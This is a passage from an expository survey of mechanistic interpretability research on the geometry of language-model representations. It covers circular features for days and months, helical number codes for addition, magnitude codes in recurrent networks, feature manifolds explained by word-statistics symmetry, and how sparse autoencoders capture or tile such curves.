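Results from language models give the theory mixed support. In GPT-2, stable latents fired more than twice as often as unstable ones, as the theory predicts. In Pythia, all nine autoencoders shared the most frequent latents, and the rarest were unique to one autoencoder, but many of the unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders agreed less as *k* increased, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This is hard to explain if the usual values of *k* are too low, because raising *k* should then bring autoencoders closer to the true features, and so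 to each other.

Even strong agreement between dictionaries wouldn't show whether the network has linear features or the dictionaries are approximating a curved surface. Nelson and colleagues treat an autoencoder as a set of flat patches that approximate such a surface. They prove that separate training runs will find nearly the same patches if the reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the surface well, and the latents that fire together are distinct and occur in varied combinations. The dictionary would then be stable even though the network had no atomic features. Conversely, Peng and colleagues argue that linear features with correlated strengths can produce the curves that others have found for dates and colours.

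## Features that need more than one direction

Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. The circle could be a single two-dimensional feature or, as Peng and colleagues suggest, two one-dimensional features with correlated strengths. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a criterion for telling the two apart.

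### Irreducible features

In their definition, a feature assigns a vector of one or more numbers to every input on which it is active. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes so that its coordinates split into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- Separable: *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
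- Mixture: the data fall into two parts that don't overlap, and in one of them *b* is always zero, so that part needs fewer dimensions.

A feature that meets neither condition, however we turn the axes, is irreducible.

Two unrelated features that never occur together, such as one for base64 and one for French poetry, form a mixture, because every activation lies on one of two axes. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair. Every place has both coordinates, so they aren't a mixture, but knowing one tells us little about the other. This independence is only approximate for real places, since nearly every town south of 50° south is in or near South America.

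The days of the week are seven points on a circle, about 51 degrees apart. However we rotate the axes, at most two days share a horizontal coordinate, so the two coordinates are far from independent. A straight line can pass through at most two of the points, so most of the data can't fit into one dimension.

Because real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that fits into a narrow band around a line. If the seven days of the week were equally common and each sat at an exact point, this index would be 2/7, or 29%. For two equally common features that never occur together, it would be at least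 50%.

They also revise the superposition hypothesis to allow for irreducible features. An activation is still a sparse sum,

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

but each *f* is now a short vector, and each matrix *V* maps it into its own small subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. They prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the activations. In their lower bound, however, doubling the dimension of the features divides the exponent by four, so a network would have reason to keep its features small.

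### Finding circles with an autoencoder

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. The sparsity penalty favours spreading many latents around a circle, with only a few active at any point, because an autoencoder that covered the circle with very few latents would need several of them at once for most points. The researchers saw this spreading when they trained an autoencoder with ten latents on an artificial circle. Neighbouring latents on the circle have similar decoder vectors, so grouping latents by the cosine similarity of those vectors should gather the latents of one feature into one cluster.

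For each cluster, the researchers rebuilt the activations from that cluster's latents alone and looked at the principal components. In GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. In three of these clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each appeared in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combination of the two indices.

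Circles for the days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B, but an inspection of roughly 2,000 clusters found no other clearly irreducible feature. Points between the main ones on these circles had sensible meanings, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first showed how strongly the feature was active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone, with a ray for each day or month.

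Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few examples. One possibility is that most irreducible features have more than two dimensions, and their indices tested only two at a time. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report a feature that needs three. They gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear map from the leading principal components predicted each held-out object's position on a sphere, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees in the best layers. They found no sign of a flat sky map, which would separate neighbouring objects at its edge. It is unclear what the models use the sphere for, because the researchers didn't intervene on it and the models can state celestial coordinates much more precisely than these predictions.

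### Two days after Saturday

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles for days and months. They gave the models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Saturday is". If Monday is 0 and Saturday is 5, adding 2 gives 7, which has a remainder of 0 when divided by 7, so the answer is Monday. On the circle, Saturday is at 257 degrees, and adding two days means turning another 103 degrees, which leads back to Monday.

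Mistral 7B gets this example right, but Llama 3 8B answers Tuesday. Overall, Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

The interventions changed the model's internal representation of the starting day. The researchers fitted a linear probe at the day's token that maps the first five principal components to a circle. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. They ran 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months.

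In layer 8 of Mistral, intervening with the probe fitted in that layer gave average log-odds of 2.58 for the new day's answer against the original one, or odds of about 13 to 1. The plane from the autoencoder cluster gave 2.01, or about 7 to 1. But the cluster's plane worked better in nearby layers. In layer 6 it gave 2.32, while the layer 8 probe had practically no effect.

In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, although these contain the circle, probably because replacing only the components left the rest of the activation encoding the old day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

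Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle. The predicted day depended mainly on the angle, as it should if the angle encodes the day. Activations in this plane are evidently enough to determine which day the model starts from. These experiments don't show how the model computes the answer from that day, and rotation around the circle is only the most natural guess.

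### A helix for numbers

There is more evidence about the calculation itself for ordinary addition. *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* found that models represent numbers with periodic features. Slowly varying ones approximate the size of an answer, and quickly varying ones settle questions such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the shape that results in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number *a* from 0 to 99 as

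h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where *C* is a fitted matrix. The first entry places the numbers along a line. Each period *T* adds a circle that the numbers go round once every *T* steps. A line and one circle make a helix, like a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalised helix. (For T = 2 the sine is always zero, so this "circle" is really one dimension that separates even numbers from odd ones.)

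To add two numbers, a model could add their angles on every circle separately. The table shows the positions for 17 + 25:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 42 |

The largest circle could identify 42 by itself, but 42 and 43 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would give the wrong answer. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10 and 180 degrees apart on the circle of period 2. Small errors can also give wrong answers on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

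Adding angles requires both coordinates of each number, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This is why a circle makes sense as a single feature. One coordinate alone doesn't contain enough information for the calculation.

To test the fit, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the one the helix predicts for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Using nine principal components instead of the helix raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula doesn't fit arbitrary data.

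In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The feedforward blocks of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into token scores. Over 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. An answer that is off by 10 still has the right position on the three smaller circles, so the error must come from the largest circle, the line or the way the model reads them.

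The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and only suspect that it uses the identity above. The evidence for a helix representing the sum was weaker in Llama. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so numbers probably have some structure that the helix doesn't capture.

### How Llama adds months

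*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) showed that Llama 3.1 8B also uses its number circles for calendar questions. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The addition happens in the feedforward block of layer 18, at the last token. Just before this block, the researchers could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with over 95% success. After it, they could change the answer instead. But when they used probes, they found no reliable circle for the answer month until layers 22 to 25.

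They then swapped parts of activations between tasks. When they moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Moving the sum from a month question into an addition problem produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting a strange variant in which the model outputs 114 instead of 14. The transferred sums were different for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. A circle of twelve months would put them at the same point, so the model can't be rotating around that circle at this stage.

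Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, perform most of the computation. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. They fall into groups that each handle one period, such as 2, 5 or 10, and the model uses the same neurons for months, days, hours and plain numbers.

Steering the model with the number circles required making them ten times larger than normal. For that reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company behind much of this work, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards.

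Engels and colleagues' interventions are still valid, because they changed the starting day at its own token, where the circle exists. But at least in Llama 3.1 8B, the circle of months helps represent only the question and the answer. The calculation in between uses other circles, so it still relies on features with more than one dimension.

### Storing position by magnitude

A circle still occupies a fixed plane, which a linear probe can find. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code without any such subspace. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single activation, the hidden state. At every step, a GRU updates this state:

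new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

The candidate depends on the current token and the old state. The gate *z*, a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, controls how much of the candidate enters the new state.

The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. In the small networks, the gates all closed gradually together over the sequence, so each symbol entered the hidden state on a smaller scale than the one before. The symbol determined the direction of its contribution, and its position in the sequence determined the size.

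For a simplified example, suppose symbol *a* has the vector (1, 0) and *b* has (0, 1), and the first three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence *a*, *b*, *a* gives

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part points towards *a*, so the network outputs *a*. It receives this output as its next input and can subtract (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The largest part now points towards *b*, so the network outputs *b*. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final *a*. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove one layer to get to the next.

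Sequences of two symbols are enough to show why a linear probe fails:

| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| *a*, *a* | (1.1, 0) |
| *a*, *b* | (1, 0.1) |
| *b*, *a* | (0.1, 1) |
| *b*, *b* | (0, 1.1) |

All four states lie on a straight line, and the second symbol alternates along it (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*), so no flat boundary can separate its two values. We can't isolate the second symbol in a subspace either, because the states differ along only one direction, which encodes both symbols. Replacing the component in that direction would replace both symbols.

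Csordás and colleagues compared three interventions on trained networks. The first assumed a separate subspace for each position and swapped its contents between sequences. The second did the same for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The third assumed the magnitude code, and replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows how often the networks then produced the intended sequence:

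| Size of hidden state | Repeats the original sequence | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the magnitude intervention worked in the two smallest network sizes. It also worked in the large networks, but these have linear subspaces, which the researchers think the intervention is flexible enough to imitate. So its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses a magnitude code. The evidence that the small networks use one also depends on the failure of the other two methods.

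A control experiment suggests that those methods don't fail just because the networks are small. When the researchers trained equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs, the subspace method worked. Feedback therefore seems necessary for the magnitude code, which makes sense if the network must subtract each symbol before it can read the next. In networks of size 64 that had learned the code, even nonlinear probes failed to decode the whole sequence at once.

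Limited space may explain the effect of network size. A separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, while the magnitude code needs only 30. Large language models also have many more features than dimensions, so Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could emerge in them, but they didn't test this. A magnitude code suits a sequence that the network reads back in a fixed order, but transformers can look up earlier tokens directly through attention. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether attention heads in one transformer encode position in the size of their outputs. Output size was only weakly related to position, and the heads used a smooth curve in two dimensions instead.

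### Which versions fail

The circles, the number helix and the magnitude code don't refute the same claim, although Lee and colleagues list all three as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis.

The circles refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They are compatible with the claim that activations are sums of fixed directions, because we can write any point on a circle as a combination of two perpendicular vectors. But neither vector means anything by itself, since any other pair of axes in the plane would work just as well and the model needs both coordinates to identify the day. The circles can pass Olah's tests of addition and scaling, and Engels and colleagues agree that these features are linear in this sense.

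The helix is a less clear case because only its circles can pass the scaling test. Doubling the coefficient on its line gives a different number. This failure may not matter much for addition, since in GPT-J a fit with only the circles raised the correct answer's score by 6.83, almost as much as the full helix did.

The magnitude code fails the scaling test because, in the example, multiplying the contribution of a *b* in second place by ten turns it into a *b* in first place. The code also satisfies one of the versions of the hypothesis that Park and colleagues distinguish while failing another. Changing the second symbol from *a* to *b* always adds the same vector, (−0.1, 0.1), so we can steer with a fixed vector even though no linear probe can read the symbol. This refutes the strong form as a claim about neural networks in general, even if we let features have several dimensions. It doesn't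 refute the strong form for language models trained on ordinary text, where the circles were found, because the evidence comes from small recurrent networks on an artificial task.

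## Feature manifolds and their origin in the statistics of text

The circles and helices found in language models suggest a general account in which the values of a concept lie on a curved set, or manifold, and an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds. The manifold is a closed loop for the days of the week, an open curve for years and a surface for places. Bhalla and colleagues say the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope, because it's an open problem whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

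### Sums of points on curves

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the activation for an input as

h = ρ₁φ₁(z₁) + ρ₂φ₂(z₂) + ρ₃φ₃(z₃) + …

Here zᵢ is the value of concept *i*, such as "Tuesday", and φᵢ(zᵢ) is the unit vector that encodes this value. The strength ρᵢ is never negative, and for any one input it is zero for most concepts. The manifold for concept *i* is the set of vectors φᵢ(zᵢ) over all values of zᵢ.

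The linear representation hypothesis is the special case where every concept has only one value. For each concept, φ is then a fixed vector *w*, the term ρw lies on a ray from the origin, and the formula becomes a sum of feature directions. Engels and colleagues had already allowed each feature its own subspace, and the manifold account adds a shape within that subspace. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar definition to study autoencoders, without claiming that networks satisfy it.

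A manifold often takes up more dimensions than its values seem to need. For example, a year is a single number, but the curve that represents it can wind through several dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that this makes more functions of the year available to the next layer, which begins by taking dot products. If the years lay on a straight line, a dot product could only return a linear function a + bz of the year z. Adding a coordinate proportional to z² lets it return any quadratic function, such as one that is high only for the middle years.

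### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues also propose a link between distances in a concept and distances on its manifold. They assume that each value has its own vector, that the vectors vary continuously with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance *d* between them: cos = g(d²), where *g* falls as *d* grows. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2cos, and g(0) = 1, so for small *d*

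‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

A small step in the concept therefore corresponds to a step on the manifold that is √(−2g′(0)) times as long. Adding up these small steps gives their theorem that the length of a path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path in the concept.

To test this, they linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between vectors through these links. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, the length of this route correlated at 0.97 with calendar distance. For the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, the vectors were in almost perfect order along the curve, but the distances didn't fit because recent years were further apart. The correlation reached 0.99 when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998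 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The support was weak for colours.

The 0.99 result for years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the simpler one had failed. The theory also assumes a distance between values without explaining why a network would encode it.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shapes to how often words occur together. Their proofs concern word vectors. Let P_ij be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and P_i and P_j their individual probabilities. The association between the two words is

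M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

which is positive if they occur together more often than by chance. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate this table of associations. The best approximation uses the table's eigenvectors, meaning the lists of numbers *v* for which Mv = λv. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, √λ times the word's entry in *v*, and those with the largest λ matter most.

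Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on the gap between them, so that January and February are as closely associated as November and December. Then M_ij = c(i − j), where we count gaps around the year and c(d) = c(−d). Each row of this 12 × 12 table is the previous row shifted by one place, which makes it a circulant matrix. Multiply it by a cosine wave with *k* cycles per year, vⱼ = cos(30°kj):

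(Mv)ᵢ = Σ c(d) cos(30°k(i − d))
= cos(30°ki) Σ c(d) cos(30°kd) + sin(30°ki) Σ c(d) sin(30°kd)

The sums run over the 12 possible gaps *d*. The last one is zero, because the terms for *d* and −*d* cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λ = Σ c(d) cos(30°kd)

So the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The same steps show that the sine wave is one too, with the same λ. Together they give month *i* the coordinates √(λ/6) (cos 30°ki, sin 30°ki). For k = 1, the months lie on a circle, with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart.

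For example, let the association start at 1 for a month with itself and halve with every month of separation. After subtracting the average vector, which removes the constant wave (k = 0), we get:

| Cycles per year | λ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

A plot of the first two principal components shows only the circle. The third component rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle. Modell and colleagues found that the circles in Mistral 7B also bend into a third dimension.

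Real text comes close to this symmetry. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that the gap between two months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in the months' associations in a sample of Wikipedia. In the resulting word vectors, neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart in the first plane and 66 degrees apart in the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60. Karkada and colleagues also found the circle in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Because "May" has another meaning, it was out of place until the prompt made clear that it was a month.

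### Years, which don't wrap around

Years don't wrap around from 1999 to 1900, so a table of associations between them isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved the case where association falls exponentially with the gap between years. The coordinates are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and sines and cosines no longer come in equal pairs.

For example, let the years run from x = −1 to x = 1, and let the association fall by a factor of *e* over half this range. The first two components are then proportional to sin(2.03x) and to cos(3.29x) minus its average. On a closed loop, both frequencies would be π. Here the first component completes only about two-thirds of a cycle, so the ends don't meet. The curve is a horseshoe, with the first and last years at its ends and the middle year at the center of the bend. Later components add higher-frequency waves, or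 ripples.

Word vectors for years, trained on Wikipedia, followed the predicted curves except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that their association with other years no longer depends only on the gap in time.

The theory also explains why linear probes can recover years and coordinates accurately. A sum of a few waves can approximate a straight line over a limited range, so a linear function of the components can estimate the year even though the years lie on a curve. The high scores of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes are therefore compatible with a curved representation.

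### Deleting the months' associations

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together. In their abstract, they describe removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. In the experiment, they instead set the entry for every pair of months in the table of associations to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts.

If the vectors had 25,000 dimensions, as many as there are words in the vocabulary, their dot products would reproduce the zeros and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the associations the researchers had deleted.

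The information about the order of the months came from other words, many of which depend on the season. "Ski", for example, occurs near "December" more often than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the researchers' model of this effect, the λ values of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so deleting 144 entries has little effect when there are many such words. Removing whole sentences would be a harsher test, because it would also remove some of the months' associations with seasonal words.

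The simplest version of the theory assumes the table has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. As a result, it usually gets the overall size of the curves wrong, though it gets their frequencies and relative sizes right. The proofs don't cover language models, where the evidence is that the shapes match.

### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by the same number of places is one kind of symmetry. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetry groups, which are sets of transformations that can be combined and undone. They proved that if a group's transformations leave the associations unchanged, the group determines which waves can serve as coordinates. The text determines the size of each wave.

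They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, where the transformations are transposition and an inversion that swaps major and minor. This symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the chords' associations. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. After they rotated the prediction to line up with the learned vectors, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.98.

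For stars, the transformations are rotations of a sphere, and the waves come in sets of three, five, seven and so on. The first set gives an object's position on the sphere, and the others add ripples. Storan and colleagues found these sets in five of the seven models from Berdnikov and Liokumovich's study of the night sky. Word vectors from just four old astronomy books also placed the objects roughly where they belong. Their average cosine similarity to the true positions was 0.55, about what the theory predicts for so little text.

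### A circle of separate features

Superposition can also turn word statistics into circles. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features spread out to limit interference, which doesn't explain why related features sit near each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that interference between correlated features can be useful. Its autoencoders learned to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if "December" also raises the output for "Christmas", the reconstruction is often more accurate. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the matching months.

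Whether a circle forms depends on how many dimensions the network has. With 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions formed a circle. Those with six to ten mostly placed features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference, and those with 12 gave every feature its own axis. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours arrangements that exploit correlations, because they need smaller weights. Filtering out interference takes a vector of length about one for each of the 10,000 words, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If the network instead projects the words onto their 1,000 leading components, the squared weights add up to only 1,000.

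In these autoencoders, each month is a separate feature that has a fixed direction and is either present or absent. The circle is only the way the 12 directions are arranged, and they satisfy the linear representation hypothesis except that they aren't nearly orthogonal. We therefore can't tell from a circle of months whether a model has one curved feature or 12 linear ones. Values that vary continuously, or a computation that depends on the arrangement, would be better evidence.

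### Could the curve be an artefact?

The plots can also be read more sceptically. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analysed votes in the US House of Representatives and found that the legislators formed a horseshoe when projected into a few dimensions. It showed that horseshoes generally appear when data have an underlying order but only the similarities between close neighbours are informative. Its analysis uses the same exponential fall-off as Karkada and colleagues' theory of years. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) similarly warn neuroscientists that the simple patterns produced by methods like PCA can mislead.

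PCA can't bend a straight line, so if a PCA plot shows a curve, the activations don't lie on a straight line. But the plot may leave out most of the structure. In the months example above, the first two components form a perfect circle but contain only 44% of the variance. Such a plot shows that similarity fades with distance, but not that the model has a two-dimensional circular feature.

A stronger test is to compare several shapes on held-out data. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) do this in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They choose a shape, such as a line, a circle or a set of separate clusters, and calculate the distances it implies between labels. They then look for a linear map from the activations to three dimensions that reproduces those distances, and measure the error on held-out examples.

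They applied this to short stories about three people, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Dates generally fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with a logarithmic scale. The shape also depended on the question. When the question was who was born in spring, rather than who was born first, the same dates formed clusters by season. The fit was far worse with randomly shuffled labels, so the method doesn't find these shapes in arbitrary data.

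The ranking of shapes is less certain. The scores were often so close that the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them, and with enough resampling even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The researchers also suggest that the logarithmic scale could come from the durations they chose, which were spaced roughly logarithmically. The method also can only compare the shapes on its list.

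Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids the list by searching for every function of a concept that a linear probe can predict. On held-out songs, films and books, the probe of Llama-2-7B predicted several functions of release year besides the year itself, some more accurately than the year. Combinations of these functions roughly separated the decades. If release years lay on a straight line, a probe could recover only the year, up to scaling. The results therefore rule out a single straight line, but not a separate direction for each decade.

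*Context Is King* (2026) compared several measures of the rings that prompts created in eight models, including a topological measure that detects loops without PCA. The measures agreed, and models with clearer rings also answered more questions about neighbouring items correctly (rank correlation 0.83). The paper acknowledges that this correlation isn't independent of scale, so larger models may simply have clearer rings and answer more accurately.

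### Counting the characters in a line

A model may not use a curve in its representations, even if the curve is genuine. Months form a circle in word vectors, which compute nothing, so a circle in a language model could be just a by-product of word statistics. Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add months by rotating around the circle of months.

Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspaces they found for dates, which lowered a Llama model's accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model's accuracy evidently depends on the information in the date subspaces, but noise there would lower it whatever shape the information had. Modell steered along the curve for years and changed the dates in the model's completions, which is closer to a test of the shape.

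*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that a model uses a curve. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare this count with the usual width, and determine whether the next word fits. For example, suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would make 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum".

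The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a line, even though a linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Six principal components were needed to capture 95% of the variance in these averages. Deleting this six-dimensional subspace in an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the subspace's contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

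Attention heads compare the count with the line width, which has a curve of its own. A simplified version with two circles shows how this can work. Put the count at angle *a* and the width at angle *b*, and let a head rotate the count by a small angle ε before taking the dot product. The score is

cos(a + ε − b)

which is highest when *b* is larger than *a* by exactly ε, meaning that the line is nearly full. If the count and the width were numbers on a line, the dot product would be a multiple of count times width. This grows with both numbers and has no peak near the limit.

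Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in the model's weights. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for counts and those for widths had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. The head's query and key matrices raised the highest similarities close to 1, with the best matches where the width was slightly larger than the count. The head then attends to the previous line break, and this attention signals that the end of the line is near.

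A single attention head can produce nearly the same output for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Adding the outputs of several heads with different offsets separates all the values. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve by its usefulness. Placing 150 counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts, while a rippled curve can keep the counts apart using vectors of similar length. Word co-occurrence can't be the direct cause here, because no word in the text gives the count and the model has to add up token lengths. But both explanations start from vectors that are more similar for neighbouring values than for distant ones, which may be why they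 lead to similar shapes.

The study covers one model and one task, and the researchers could draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to look for. They first noticed it through ten dictionary features. Each feature is active over its own range of counts, and usually two are active at once. The researchers regard these features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The curve gives the simpler account of how the heads work, but they could find the features without labels.

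## How sparse autoencoders represent manifolds

The ten dictionary features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku each cover one stretch of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders usually represent manifolds piece by piece like this. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has to preserve the shape of any manifold they lie on, because its output is nearly the same set of points. But it can divide that shape among its latents in different ways.

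### Capture, shattering and dilution

Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius one, 51 degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees. At least three kinds of dictionary could reconstruct them:

| Regime | Latents for the circle | Latents that rebuild Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Two, along perpendicular axes | Both, with strengths of 0.62 and 0.78 |
| Shattering | Seven, one for each day | The Tuesday latent alone, with a strength of 1 |
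| Dilution | Seven or more, each active on several neighbouring days | Those centred on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with strengths of 0.45 |

Let *k* be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains a manifold (two for a circle). An autoencoder captures the manifold to precision ε if one fixed set of at most *k* latents reconstructs every point on it to within ε. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for the alternatives, shattering and dilution. In shattering, different latents cover different pieces of the manifold with little overlap. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and their ranges overlap, but no small set reconstructs the whole manifold.

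Training for sparsity favours tiling if the autoencoder has enough latents, as Engels and colleagues saw with their artificial circle. Averaged over the week, the strengths of the two perpendicular latents add up to 1.27 (ignoring signs), while the total is only 1 if each day has its own latent. Tiling therefore gives a sparser representation of each day, but it uses seven latents in the dictionary instead of two.

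### The capture theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from four conditions:

- The manifold lies in a flat space of *k* dimensions.
- The dictionary contains *k* decoder vectors that span exactly this space.
- The dot product of any two decoder vectors is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle, this limit is 1/3.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the manifold with a small error.

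An idealised decoder can then rebuild every point from those *k* vectors, with an error of the same order.

The second condition assumes that training has already found the right vectors, and whether it does is much of what we want to know. The idealised decoder also replaces the trained encoder with a search that adds one decoder vector at a time and can use negative coefficients.

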